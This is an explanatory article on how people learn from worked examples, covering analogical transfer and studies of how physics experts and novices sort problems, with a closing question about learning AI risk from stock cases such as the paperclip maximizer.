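# How people learn from worked examples: expert and novice sorting, analogical transfer, and what they predict about learning AI risk from stock cases

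## What does learning from a worked example involve?

A worked example is a problem presented with the steps of its solution, such as one that a physics textbook solves in full before setting a dozen more. Research on worked examples, in cognitive psychology and education, overlaps with research on expertise and on how people apply an idea from one situation to another. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser found in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981) that people with years of physics training group textbook problems by the law that solves them, while students who have just finished a first course group them by the objects they contain. People also often fail to think of an earlier case that would help them, even when they can be shown to remember it, as Gentner (2025) reviews in *Analogy*. Beginners often learn more from studying solutions than from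 searching for them, an effect that Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, describes as robust for problems with a fixed solution procedure.

### Three problems about a block

A 2 kg block starts from rest and slides down a frictionless slope from a height of 5 m. How fast is it moving at the bottom?

1. At the top the block is still, and its energy is all due to its height: mass × gravity × height = 2 × 9.8 × 5 = 98 joules.
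2. At the bottom its energy is all motion: ½ × mass × speed² = ½ × 2 × v² = v².
3. Without friction the block loses no energy on the way, so the two amounts are equal: v² = 98.
4. The speed is √98, or about 9.9 m/s.

The principle is the conservation of energy. Call this the slide problem.

Now the same block sits on a smooth, level table, against a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter. Someone squeezes the spring by 0.1 m and lets go. How fast does the block leave? The squeezed spring stores ½ × stiffness × compression² = ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1 joule. All of that energy goes into the block's motion, so v² = 1 and the block leaves at 1 m/s. This problem has no slope or fall and uses a new formula for the stored energy, but the reasoning is the same as before, because we still find the energy at the start and at the end and set the two equal.

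The force problem uses the same block on the same 30-degree slope but asks how hard the slope pushes on the block. A student could reuse the drawing from the slide problem unchanged, but would need Newton's second law (net force equals mass times acceleration) instead of conservation of energy. The block neither sinks into the slope nor lifts off it, so its acceleration at right angles to the surface is zero. The slope's push must therefore balance the part of the block's weight that presses into the slope, which is 2 × 9.8 × cos 30°, or about 17 newtons.

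The surface features of a problem are its objects, setting and wording. In physics, Chi and colleagues counted as surface features the objects in a problem, the physics terms in its text, and the physical arrangement, such as a block on a slope. Even a technical term like "friction" can be a surface feature, because its presence does not by itself tell a student which law to use. Deep structure is the principle or pattern of causes that determines how to solve the problem, which in mechanics means the applicable law. The slide and spring problems have the same deep structure, though they have few surface features in common. The slide and force problems are nearly identical on the surface, but they ask different questions and so differ in deep structure. Chi and colleagues deliberately built pairs like the slide and force problems. In one pair, both problems begin with the same description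 of a man lowering himself on a rope that runs over a pulley to a counterweight, but one asks for the tension in the rope and the other asks how fast he hits the ground.

Deep structure is a little less clear-cut than this suggests, because some problems can be solved with more than one principle. A slope that rises 5 m at 30 degrees is 10 m long, and Newton's second law gives the block an acceleration of 4.9 m/s² along it. Then v² = 2 × 4.9 × 10 = 98, the same answer as before, but without using energy. Some of Chi and colleagues' own problems could be solved with either forces or energy, and they classified each by the principle that seemed to give the simplest or most elegant solution. Identifying a problem's deep structure therefore takes judgment from someone who knows the field. In mechanics the judgment is fairly harmless, since both methods give the same answer.

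### From one problem to the next

Suppose a student has studied the slide problem and now faces the spring problem. The slide problem is the source, the example already in memory, which Gentner and others also call the base. The spring problem is the target, the new problem the example might apply to. An analogy connects the two. Gentner defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other.

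To use the analogy, a student looking at a spring must first think of the slide problem, a step called retrieval. The next step, mapping, is working out which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the target. The height of the slope corresponds to the compression of the spring, the energy due to height to the energy in the spring, and the speed at the bottom to the speed on release. A student can fail at either step. They may never think of the slide problem, or they may think of it at once but then look for a height to put into the old formula, even though nothing on the table changes height.

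Gentner adds a further stage, evaluation, because an analogy can suggest conclusions that are false of the target. For example, the mass cancels out in the slide problem, so a block of any mass would reach the bottom at 9.9 m/s, and a student might conclude that mass makes no difference. But mass does not cancel in the spring problem, where a 4 kg block would leave at about 0.7 m/s instead of 1 m/s. The student would have mistaken an incidental feature of the slide problem for part of its principle, and nothing in that problem alone would reveal the mistake.

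Comparing the two solutions may leave the student with a rule more general than either. When an object starts with stored energy and nothing adds or removes energy on the way, the energy at the start can be set equal to the energy at the end. This is a schema, a general category held in memory together with the conditions for applying it and what to do when it applies. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000), a review of worked-example research, describes schemas as the memory structures that let experts recognize a type of problem and recall a suitable procedure. The conditions matter as much as the procedure, because a student who has learned only to equate two energies will try it on the force problem, which has a slope and a block but doesn't involve comparing a start and an end.

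Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, such as the carried digit in a sum done in the head. In young adults it has room for three to five meaningful items, according to Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010). A beginner can fill it with the mass, the height, the angle and a half-remembered formula, while someone who has the energy schema may hold the whole arrangement as a single item. The best-known explanation of why solved problems help beginners starts from cognitive load, which is the demand a task makes on working memory.

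Schemas take time to form. Atkinson and colleagues place worked examples within a model of skill learning by Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in which learners begin by solving new problems through analogy with examples they know. They then form rules they can put into words. With long practice, their performance becomes quick and nearly automatic, and learners who have practiced many kinds of problems can often recall a solution directly. The stages overlap, so one person may use rules on a familiar problem and analogy on an unfamiliar one. Studying examples is most useful while learners rely on analogy and form their first rules. They need to practice solving problems to become fast.

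Transfer means using what one learned from one problem on another. It can help or harm. A student who sees a slope and starts writing energy equations for the force problem shows negative transfer. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, call transfer near when the two contexts are very alike, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine is much like the old one, and far when the contexts seem remote from each other, as when a chess player applies "take control of the center" to politics. Solving a second slide problem with a different height is clearly near transfer. Far transfer would mean using the energy schema in a different subject, as when an accountant who learned it in a physics class traces missing money by reasoning that whatever was there at the start must be somewhere at the end.

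Between those extremes, "near" and "far" are loose terms, as Perkins and Salomon admit. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings of different sizes among three pegs, and a story about three monsters who pass crystal globes to one another under logically equivalent rules. They leave open whether going from the rings to the monsters is near or far transfer, since the logic is the same and everything else is different. The spring problem raises a milder form of the same difficulty. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, listed nine dimensions along which a transfer can be near or far. They think a single figure for how much far transfer people achieve would be misguided, because the studies behind it measured different things.

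Researchers often compare two groups of learners using a standardized effect size such as Hedges' g. This is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, with a correction for small samples. If g = 0.5, the average learner in the better group scored half a standard deviation above the other group's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is higher than about 69 percent of the other group.

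### Worked examples and their neighbors

Many things people call examples are not worked examples. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the term has no precise definition, but say that worked examples typically contain a problem statement and a step-by-step procedure for solving it. MIT's *Worked Examples*, a guide for university teachers, lists the task, the procedure and the solution. An explanation of the steps is optional. According to LearnLab's *Worked examples*, a reference page from a learning-science center in Pittsburgh, authors sometimes explain each step and sometimes leave the explanation out so that students will supply it.

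In one worked example from the review by Atkinson and colleagues, a ballot box holds 3 red balls and 2 white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting them back. The problem is to find the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white one. The solution multiplies the chance of red on the first draw, 3/5, by the chance of white on the second, 2/4, to get 3/10. It gives no explanation for any step, such as why the denominator drops from 5 to 4 or why the two chances are multiplied. A reader who works out that a ball has left the box, and that both events must happen, is producing a self-explanation, a learner's own account of why a step follows. Renkl reports that many learners do not do this unprompted, so they can read the whole solution and learn only the arithmetic.

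An illustration gives an instance of an idea, and perhaps a sentence of explanation, but no problem to solve. An example is "Water behind a dam has energy because of its height." *Teaching the science of learning* (Weinstein, Madan and Sumeracki, 2018) recommends that teachers illustrate abstract ideas with concrete examples, but warns that novices often notice and remember an example's surface details instead of its structure.

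A case study is a detailed account of something that happened, such as a report on a train that ran away down a mountain grade. The reader learns the circumstances, what the crew did and how it ended, but may have to work out what the problem was and which details mattered. The crew's actions may have been wrong, and the outcome isn't necessarily a solution, because a train can stop safely after a bad decision.

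A thought experiment consists of an imagined situation and a question about it. Galileo asked his readers to imagine a ball that rolls down one smooth ramp and up another until it regains its starting height. He then asked them to imagine lowering the second ramp until it lies flat. The ball can now never regain its height, so it should never stop. The answer comes from reasoning about the situation rather than from watching a ball. Authors differ in how much of this reasoning they write out.

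| | Problem | Steps | Solution | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Stated | Shown in order | Given | Sometimes |
| Illustration | None | None | None | Often, briefly |
| Case study | Present, often unmarked | What people did, right or wrong | An outcome, not always the right answer | Varies |
| Thought experiment | Imagined | Sometimes written out | A conclusion to reason toward | Varies |

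A case study can become a worked example if someone adds the steps of a sound analysis, as a law teacher might do with a court case. Renkl lists legal analysis, medical diagnosis and negotiation among the subjects where researchers have tried this. He calls such content ill-structured, meaning that no procedure leads automatically to the right answer and the steps are rules of thumb.

Examples of this kind also require the learner to follow two subjects at once. In one set of materials that Renkl describes, two people argue about whether to resettle the lynx in a German forest, and students are meant to learn how to support a position with evidence, consider an alternative, and meet a counterargument. Renkl calls argumentation the learning domain and the lynx the exemplifying domain. Most students can take in the block and slope of a physics problem at a glance, but the lynx takes some understanding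 of its own, and a student who cannot follow that part of the conversation will miss the argumentative move it was meant to exemplify. A student may also follow every word and learn about lynxes but not about argumentation.

### The question about AI risk

Newcomers to AI risk, the study of how artificial intelligence might cause serious harm, often learn about it through stock cases, which are stories, thought experiments or incidents that a field uses repeatedly to introduce an idea. One of the most familiar is the paperclip maximizer, a machine imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Someone who has read about it has a source in memory. We can then ask whether they have also acquired a schema, whether they would think of the case when faced with a real system that has nothing to do with paperclips, and whether they could map it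 correctly. Psychologists have asked the same kinds of questions about blocks, springs and puzzles for decades. Their experiments mostly used problems with known answers, set by people who agreed on those answers. Specialists in AI risk disagree about a good deal, including which principles their best-known cases exemplify, so it is unclear how much of what holds for students of mechanics will hold for students of AI risk.

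## How do experts and novices sort the same problems?

The claim that physicists sort problems by law and beginners sort them by object rests on four small studies at the University of Pittsburgh. In the first, Chi and colleagues had sixteen people sort textbook problems. In the second, they tried to confirm the result with problems chosen or written for the purpose. In the third and fourth, they asked a few people to describe what they knew and how they would start on a problem. Only the first study had enough people for its averages to mean much, and even it had just eight in each group.

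### Sixteen people and 24 cards

The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Everyone got the same 24 problems, typed on index cards without diagrams, and grouped the ones they would solve in similar ways. The problems came from a standard textbook, Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, with three from each of eight chapters. Participants had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the answers first. They then sorted the cards a second time and explained their piles.

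Simple counts hardly separated the groups. Experts made 8.4 piles on average and novices made 8.6. Each person's four largest piles held about 80 percent of the cards among experts and 74 percent among novices. Both groups nearly repeated their first sort on the second try, which suggests that the novices were following some rule rather than guessing. In *Empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer later reported that simple statistics on card sorts usually fail to tell experts from novices.

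Experts took longer over the first sort, 45 seconds a problem against 30, and Chi and colleagues suggest that they may have been processing each problem more deeply to find its principle. The gap may not be real. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, a companion report with the same date, left out one outlier and gave about 40 seconds for experts and 37 for novices. (Dropping one person can't lower the experts' average and also raise the novices', so the two calculations must have differed in some other way as well.)

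The groups differed in which cards they put together. Seven of the eight novices put a problem about a block on a 30-degree slope with another problem about a block on a slope. Six of the eight experts put it with a problem about a spring, because energy conservation solves both. All eight novices also paired a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disk, so they were doing more than matching words. Chi and colleagues picked out these pairs because people agreed on them most, so they show the contrast at its strongest.

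Experts and novices also named their piles differently. Of the 20 names that at least two people in a group used, only five appeared in both groups: angular motion, springs, center of mass, momentum principles and work. Each group made 192 placements, with eight people sorting 24 cards each. Experts put just over half of theirs under Newton's second law, energy principles or momentum principles. Novices spread theirs more widely, over piles such as springs, inclined planes, friction and pulleys.

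The low overlap and the lopsided pairs are measurements, but it takes some interpretation to conclude from them that novices see objects and experts see laws. Angular motion was the novices' most common category name and the experts' fourth most common. Chi and colleagues say that the experts' four main categories all involve laws of physics, while the novices' are mostly objects and other surface characteristics, so the same name seems to count as deep when experts use it and perhaps as superficial when novices do. A novice's pile called "kinetic energy" is also ambiguous. Chi and colleagues count physics terms that appear in a problem's text as surface features, but a student might have meant the beginnings of a principle, and the first study gives no way to tell which.

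### Separating objects from laws

A more basic problem with ordinary textbook questions is that the piles people make may not show how they sorted. If most of the spring problems in a set call for energy conservation, someone who sorts by springs will make nearly the same pile as someone who sorts by energy.

The solution is to use problems that pair the same objects with different laws, and different objects with the same law. Andrew Judkis, an electrical engineering student who worked on the project, chose or wrote 20 such problems. Each had a main object or arrangement, such as a spring, pulley or slope, and came under one of three headings: forces, energy or momentum.

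Three of the problems show how this works. Problems 7 and 18 both have springs, but energy conservation solves 7 and a force law solves 18. Problem 19 has a pulley, and energy conservation solves it. A person who goes by objects should put 7 with 18, and a person who goes by laws should put 7 with 19. Chi and colleagues published the piles of four people:

| | Problem 7 (spring, energy) | Problem 18 (spring, forces) | Problem 19 (pulley, energy) |
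|---|---|---|---|
| H.P., one mechanics course | Spring | Spring | A block hanging down |
| M.H., fourth-year physics major | Forces, with springs | Energy, with springs | Forces, with a pulley |
| G.V., graduate student | Energy | Momentum | Energy |
| V.V., professor | Energy | Newton's third law | Energy |

H.P. and V.V. did what the two explanations predict. M.H. is harder to categorize because he named laws but divided each one by object, putting force problems with springs, pulleys and slopes in separate piles. By Judkis's classification, he also chose the wrong law for both spring problems, though forces was a reasonable choice for problem 19, where either method works. G.V. sorted entirely by law but disagreed with Judkis on four of the 20 problems, including 18, so a student can evidently learn to sort by principle before reliably picking the right one.

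Problems 13 and 17 are worded misleadingly. Both mention energy, but the main principle in each is conservation of momentum. H.P. put just these two together and called them "Conservation of Energy," the only pile he named after a law. This helps with the ambiguity in the first study because it shows that a novice can take a category that sounds like a physics principle from a problem's wording. But M.H. also put both problems in an energy pile, and G.V. put one of them in an energy pile, so the wording also misled people with several more years of physics.

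The problem set also did not fully cross surface features with physics principles. Springs appeared in problems for all three principles, but every collision problem was a momentum problem, and the only problem with one block on top of another was a force problem. Sorting by surface features and sorting by principle would put those problems in the same piles, so only part of the set could distinguish the two explanations.

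This study is better seen as four illustrations, with one person at each level of training, than as a replication of the first, which is how Chi and colleagues describe it. The professor had also spent considerable time thinking about how to solve the same 20 problems, for the fourth study, before he sorted them. His sorting also served as a check on Judkis's classification and differed from it on one problem. A general finding about novices would require many more of them. Mason and Singh had whole classes sort problems in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, and their results contrasted with the 1981 ones.

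Chi and colleagues' companion report describes another sorting task, in which 16 people, from C students to graduate students, sorted 40 problems and then split and merged their piles as far as they liked. One expert, C.D., began with six piles based on principles and merged them into two, conservation laws and equations of motion. When C.D. split piles instead, the smaller piles were based on physical arrangements, such as tension problems. A C student, J.T., started with piles like "tension in rope" and divided them until each pile held one problem. Experts seem to have the novices' categories too, one level below their own. However, the report discusses only a sample of the 16 people, and Chi and colleagues do not treat the result as definitive.

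### What people know about an inclined plane

Sorting shows which problems a person groups together but not what they know about them, so in the third study Chi and colleagues read 20 of the category names, including "inclined plane" and "Newton's second law," to two experts and two novices. Each person had three minutes per name to say everything they could about such problems and how to solve them.

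H.P., who seems to be the novice from the previous study, knew a lot about inclined planes. He mentioned the angle, the mass and height of the block, whether there was friction, the coefficients of friction for a block at rest and a moving block, and the other forces that might act. He brought up conservation of energy only at the end. M.G., an expert, started with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and said when particular force equations apply. She then covered much the same details as H.P.

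To compare these answers more closely, Chi and colleagues rewrote them as if-then rules, which psychologists call production rules. The "if" part is a condition and the "then" part is something to do. They looked for remarks that already had this form, or nearly had it, and in some cases supplied the condition themselves from the context. Here are some of the rules for inclined planes, lightly reworded:

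| | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Expert M.S. | the plane is smooth | use conservation of mechanical energy |
| Expert M.S. | the plane is not smooth | use the work done by friction |
| Expert M.G. | the problem is about equilibrium | set the sum of the forces to zero |
| Novice H.P. | a block is resting on the plane | find its mass, and find out whether there is friction |
| Novice H.P. | the block is at rest | (nothing) |
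| Novice P.D. | there is a pulley | try to neglect it |

The experts' rules are mostly methods for solving the problem, while the novices' are mostly lists of what to look up. Three of the eight rules from H.P., a novice, have no "then" part. He knew that it mattered whether the block was at rest but didn't say what to do about it.

Chi and colleagues go further and say that none of the novices' rules contains an explicit solution procedure. That seems too strong. P.D. said that to find the coefficient of friction you slowly tilt the plane until the block starts to move, which is a good way to measure it. P.D. also said that a ball rolled down one frictionless slope will climb to the same height on a slope facing it. This is Galileo's result, and it follows from conservation of energy, but P.D. didn't connect it to that law.

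The clearest numerical difference is in how often experts and novices said when a law applies. In the companion report, Chi and colleagues counted how many of the four people's statements about conservation of energy, across all 20 names, specified when the law applies. The experts did so in 10 of 22 and 9 of 21 statements, and the novices in 1 of 22 and none of 13. H.P., a novice, talked about the law as often as M.S., an expert, but hardly ever said when to use it. A student with the same gap might well try to use conservation of energy on the force problem.

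Part of the difference may come from practice at explaining physics rather than doing it. In another study in the companion report, four experts and four B students reviewed a textbook chapter for five minutes, then summarized it aloud with the book still available. The experts stated Newton's laws more completely. Among them, S.D. gave the summary of the first law that sounded most like a novice's, and Chi and colleagues wonder whether this was because he had never taught mechanics. People who only solve problems may know when a law applies without ever having put it into words, as teachers have to.

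The link between the category names and schemas in memory is also an inference. Chi and colleagues concede that novices might have made up their object categories on the spot because they were asked to sort cards. They answer that similar names appeared in different tasks. This is some evidence, but the tasks overlapped. The researchers supplied the names in the third study, and judging by participants' initials, several people took part in more than one study.

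### The same words and different inferences

In the fourth study, two physicists who had often taught introductory mechanics and two students who had earned A grades in the subject read the 20 crossed problems and thought aloud about their "basic approach" to each. They then stated the approach and the features of the problem that had led them to it.

The physicists answered with principles, such as conservation of momentum. Chi and colleagues call their agreement nearly perfect and attribute three apparent disagreements to terminology, since J.L. kept "work" separate from "energy" when friction was involved and V.V. did not. The published answers also differ on two other problems. For problem 6, V.V. named momentum and energy while J.L. named only energy, and for problem 9 he leaned toward forces, without being sure, while she chose energy. The novices could not answer in these terms. They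 either described problem solving in general (work out what is happening, think of formulas that relate things) or went straight to the equations for the specific problem.

Experts and novices gave almost completely different features as reasons. Novices named friction, gravity, a pulley, an inclined plane and a spring, which all appear in the problem text. Apart from J.L.'s five mentions of springs, the experts named things like "before and after situation," "no external force" and "given initial conditions." Chi and colleagues call these second-order features, meaning features that the solver has to work out from what is stated in the problem.

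In one problem, a girl on a motionless merry-go-round throws a rock. V.V. seems to have noticed that she has the rock at one time and not at a later time, which makes it a before-and-after situation. If nothing outside is twisting the merry-go-round, the total angular momentum must be the same at both times, so conservation of momentum applies. He could infer "no external forces" from the words "neglecting friction," but sometimes he had to infer it from what the text left out, as in a problem about two wheels that suddenly become coupled, where the text mentions nothing else that could act on them. Problems about a single instant, such as the moment a rope breaks, led him to force laws instead. Chi and colleagues inferred these links between text and feature from his remarks, and they say that such inferences are difficult and must be speculative.

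The experts often named different second-order features. Chi and colleagues note in the companion report that 14 of the 24 expert features were mentioned by only one of the two experts, whereas the novices, who were naming words on the page, differed on just one. Savelsbergh (2002), citing the 1981 paper, says that in many conceptual subjects besides physics, the features that matter are generally second-order.

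The most detailed record is J.L.'s protocol, or transcript of her thinking aloud, for problem 16, about a block dropped onto a spring. According to Chi and colleagues, it went like this:

1. She read that a block of mass M is dropped from a height X, and paused. "Dropped" and "height X" made her think of conservation of energy.
2. That gave her something to check. Energy conservation needs a definite start and a definite end, so she read on with the end in mind.
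3. The problem turned out to be about the maximum compression of the spring. At that moment the block is briefly still, which is a definite end, and she now had a before-and-after situation.
4. Nothing in the problem drained energy away, so the principle held.
5. She described the equation in words: the potential energy at the top equals the potential energy of the spring at the bottom.

Chi and colleagues observed her pauses and remarks, but they inferred the steps between them, such as a word triggering a principle that then directed her reading. They based this inference partly on what she said when they questioned her afterwards.

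A novice who read the same problem said nothing until the end. He then connected the falling block with the formula for weight, F = Mg, and the spring with the formula for its force, F = −kx. Both had an F in them, so he set them equal. If a 2 kg block is dropped from 1 m above a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter, his method gives a compression of 19.6 ÷ 200, or about 0.1 m. That is how far the spring would compress if someone set the block down on it gently. The method ignores height, so it gives the same answer for a drop from any height. Conservation of energy takes the height into account. The block falls 1 + x meters in all, where x is the compression, so the energy it loses in falling, 19.6 × (1 + x), equals the energy stored in the spring, ½ × 200 × x², and x comes to about 0.55 m.

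There is fairly good evidence that the novices didn't simply miss the important words. In a separate task, Chi and colleagues had experts and novices circle the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was, and the two groups circled largely the same ones. The two published accounts differ on the details. According to one, there were eight people in each group, and the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. According to the other, there were six in each group, and they agreed on a common set of words in 19 of the 20 problems, but experts picked out additional cues in seven. Judging a problem's difficulty also isn't the same as choosing a method to solve it.

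Experts appealed to a physical principle in 30 percent of the reasons they gave for their choices, and novices in 9 percent. Novices more often said that a problem was hard to visualize, or that they had never done one like it.

Novices make plenty of inferences too. For the companion report, two physics professors and two first-year physics majors with A grades solved five problems aloud. The experts drew an average of 12.75 inferences and the novices 10.58, which is not a reliable difference. Drawing the right inferences mattered more than how many they drew. In one problem, a block slides down a slope at constant speed, and the solver must find how far it would travel if sent back up at a given initial speed. Constant speed means that friction cancels gravity's pull along the slope. On the way up both act downhill, so the block slows at twice the rate it would under gravity alone. One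 professor saw the link between friction and the angle of the slope almost immediately. C.H., a novice, also inferred that the forces must cancel, and wrote down all the equations he needed. But he never used them to connect the friction to the angle, and he left the unknown coefficient of friction in his answer.

### Which comes first, the category or the representation?

A solver's representation of a problem is their internal model of it, made up of the given information, the goal, and anything they have inferred. Chi and colleagues offer two accounts of how this representation relates to sorting.

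One possibility is that people first build a representation of the problem and then sort by it. Chi and colleagues take this from McDermott and Larkin (1978), who proposed that a physics solver works through four stages: the words of the problem, a naive picture of the objects and where they are, a scientific picture made up of forces, energies and momenta, and finally the equations. Novices would sort mainly from the naive picture, which requires no physics, and experts from the scientific one. This would explain why the experts took longer over the first sort, although the times in the companion report differ so little that the difference may not need explaining.

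The other possibility is that solvers categorize a problem early, from a few cues, and then use what they know about that type of problem to decide what to look for next. Chi and colleagues prefer this account. They cite Hinsley, Hayes and Simon (1978), who found that college students could classify algebra word problems very quickly, sometimes from the first phrase. On hearing "a river steamer," a student might expect a problem about going upstream and downstream. J.L. also proposed her first principle after reading about a fifth of a problem, on average. Chi and colleagues add that people took no more than 45 seconds to read and sort each card, but that seems long enough to form a scientific picture of a short problem, so the timing fits either account.

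By the end of the paper, Chi and colleagues describe something closer to a loop, in which words suggest a category, the category suggests what to check, and the check can confirm the category or overturn it. On this account, experts and novices are more alike at the start of a problem than the sorting results suggest. On problem 13, one of the two with misleading talk of energy, J.L. first thought of conservation of energy, then switched to conservation of angular momentum. The wording may have misled her just as it misled H.P. and M.H., except that she went on to check. However, this is one changed answer from one physicist, and Chi and colleagues had encouraged her to report her hunches as they came.

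## Does the expert-novice difference hold up?

Eight volunteers can show that some novices sort by objects, but not how common this is in a class or how much students differ. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016, first published in 2011), Mason and Singh gave 25 mechanics problems to three introductory classes of 109, 114 and 180 students. The students had 50 minutes to group the problems by similarity of solution, name each group and explain it. The largest class used calculus and consisted mainly of future engineers, physicists and mathematicians. The other two used only algebra, and most of their students were interested in health professions. Twenty-one physics graduate students and seven professors also did the task.

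An exact repeat of the 1981 study was impossible. Chi and colleagues had apparently discarded most of their problems, and Mason and Singh could recover only the seven that the 1981 paper identified, including the pair about the man on the rope. They gave these seven to the class of 109, along with 18 others. The table shows the percentage of people who used each category:

| Category | 1981 novices (8) | 1981 experts (8) | Algebra class, seven original problems (109) | Calculus class, other problems (180) |
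|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50 | 0 | 19 | 18 |
| Pulleys | 38 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Springs | 75 | 25 | 23 | 30 |
| Friction | 25 | 0 | 51 | 27 |
| Newton's second law | 0 | 75 | 18 | 38 |
| Energy principles | 0 | 75 | 31 | 73 |
| Momentum principles | 25 | 75 | 11 | 64 |

Mason and Singh found the zeros for the 1981 novices hard to reconcile with their own results, even allowing for the small group. Part of the discrepancy may come from how Chi and colleagues reported their categories. They listed only category names that at least two people in a group had used, so a zero could mean that one student had used the name. If 31 percent of students make an energy category, a random group of eight will include no more than one of them about a quarter of the time. But the 1981 novices came from calculus-based courses, and at the calculus class's rate of 73 percent, the chance is less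 than one in a thousand. That class sorted different problems and was still taking the course, which may explain some of the gap. Physics teaching may also have changed in response to the 1981 study.

About half of the algebra students still made a surface category for friction. Naming a category after a law is also easier than putting the right problems in it. Mason and Singh rated a category as good only if it was based on the principles that solve the problems in it, and if a problem needed two principles, the student had to give both. Nearly three quarters of the calculus students had an energy category, but on the set without the original problems, they put an average of only 34 percent of the problems into good categories. The algebra students averaged 19 percent.

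Students in the same class varied widely, and the calculus students overlapped a great deal with the graduate students. The professors did much better than either group, and the gap between them and the graduate students was larger than the gap between the graduate students and the calculus class. That is a problem for the 1981 study, because its experts were graduate students. The professors also made mistakes, such as choosing a work and energy principle for a problem that needed momentum, but some corrected them when Mason and Singh asked them to look again.

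Interviews suggested that piles can understate what students know. One student preferred "friction" as a category because he found "force" too vague, given how many problems Newton's laws can solve. Professors also made piles for friction and tension, but as secondary categories for problems they also put under a law. They were more confident than the students that the task called for very broad categories.

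### How much depends on the cards?

Attempts to repeat the 1981 result seem to fail often, although the evidence is informal. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) reports from an informal survey of physics education researchers that most attempts fail and that the failures don't get published, but it gives no count. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) calls the experiment "notoriously difficult to replicate." Its author, a physics teacher, gave 60 old exam problems to OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking and judged that the model's sorting was not novice-like. To know how much that means, we would need students and professors to sort the same problems.

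An earlier study by Veldhuis (1990) suggests that the results depend partly on the choice of cards. As Wolf and colleagues recount, he tested 94 introductory students, five students who had just finished a course in classical mechanics, and 20 professors. Each person sorted one of four sets of problems. One set imitated the 1981 cards and another used similar textbook problems, and Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from either. The other two sets fully crossed objects with laws. For example, one had 16 problems that paired springs, ramps, pulleys and physics terms with each of four laws. On the crossed sets, the professors sorted by law, as Chi and colleagues would predict, but the novices' sorting was more complex than sorting by object. Mason and Singh cite Veldhuis as corroborating the 1981 study, but only the two crossed sets did so, and mainly for the professors.

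Wolf and colleagues tried to find out what makes a set of cards work. At Michigan State University, 18 physics professors and 23 students who had completed at least a semester of physics sorted 50 problems. The researchers did not mark the piles against a right answer. They measured how far each person's sort was from everyone else's:

1. Draw a line between two cards whenever a person puts them in the same pile. Someone who sorts four cards into {1, 2, 3} and {4} has lines between 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3.
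2. Do the same for another person. Someone who sorts the cards into {1, 2} and {3, 4} has lines between 1 and 2, and between 3 and 4.
3. Count the lines you would have to erase or add to turn one drawing into the other. Here you would erase two and add one, so the distance is three.

They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few dimensions along which people differ most. The largest difference was between "stackers," who made a few large piles and often put a card in more than one, and "spreaders," who made many small piles. This difference had little to do with physics. The second largest was between professors and students.

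Their distance measure probably exaggerates the importance of stacking. A pile of ten cards has 45 lines between cards, and a pile of five has ten. Someone who sorts 50 cards into five piles of ten therefore has 225 lines, while someone who makes ten piles of five has 100. Their sorts are at least 125 lines apart, even if the second person only divided each of the first person's piles in half. So we shouldn't conclude that people's preferred pile size matters more than their expertise, but differences in pile size could easily hide differences in expertise when researchers compare whole sorts.

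In his dissertation, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) used the same data to test how well smaller sets of cards separated professors from students. He drew 40,000 random sets of five problems and 275,000 random sets of ten from the original 50, and recalculated the distances for each set using only its cards. Some sets hardly separated the groups, and others separated them almost completely. The sets that worked best drew on a wide range of textbook chapters, used easy problems, and called for different kinds of procedure, such as making a flow chart of a solution strategy as well as calculating. Together with one less important property, these properties accounted for about 43 percent of the variation among the ten-problem sets.

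Nobody sorted the smaller sets on their own, though. Everyone had seen all 50 problems, and people might sort ten cards differently if they saw only those ten. With 315,000 sets and 41 people, some sets would separate the groups by chance, so the sets that separated them best need testing on new people. Wolf left out surface features because he couldn't quantify them, so we can't tell from his analysis whether it helps to cross objects with laws, as Veldhuis did.

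Wolf's word for this kind of selection, "rigging," makes it sound worse than it is, because researchers have to choose their cards with some care to tell sorting by object from sorting by law. Coley and Tanner and their co-authors did this for biology and report that their purpose-built card set reliably distinguishes experts from novices. But the size of the difference then depends partly on the cards. If 70 percent of students sort one set by surface features, we can't assume that 70 percent will sort another set that way.

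### Do people who sort by principle solve more problems?

In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) asked people whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on deep structure, but surface similarity clearly hurt their performance. Novices relied mostly on surface features, although they could sometimes use principles. In a second experiment, among novices with the same amount of training, those who reasoned more from principles categorized problems more like experts and scored higher on problem solving. Researchers have also found that in evolutionary biology, people who paid more attention to surface features tended to be worse at solving problems.

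This is more informative than a comparison between professors and first-year students, who differ in age, ability and years of practice. But it doesn't show that sorting by principle makes people better at solving problems. Practice at solving problems might teach students to notice principles, or more able students might be better at both.

A study that follows the same people over time avoids some of these difficulties. Schoenfeld and Herrmann (1982) had students sort mathematics problems before and after an intensive month-long course in problem solving. The students first grouped problems by the words and objects in them, but after the course they sorted more like experts, by the principles or methods that would solve the problems. Part of this change could have come from sorting twice, or from learning which labels mathematicians use, so we can't tell what the course did from the before-and-after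 difference alone.

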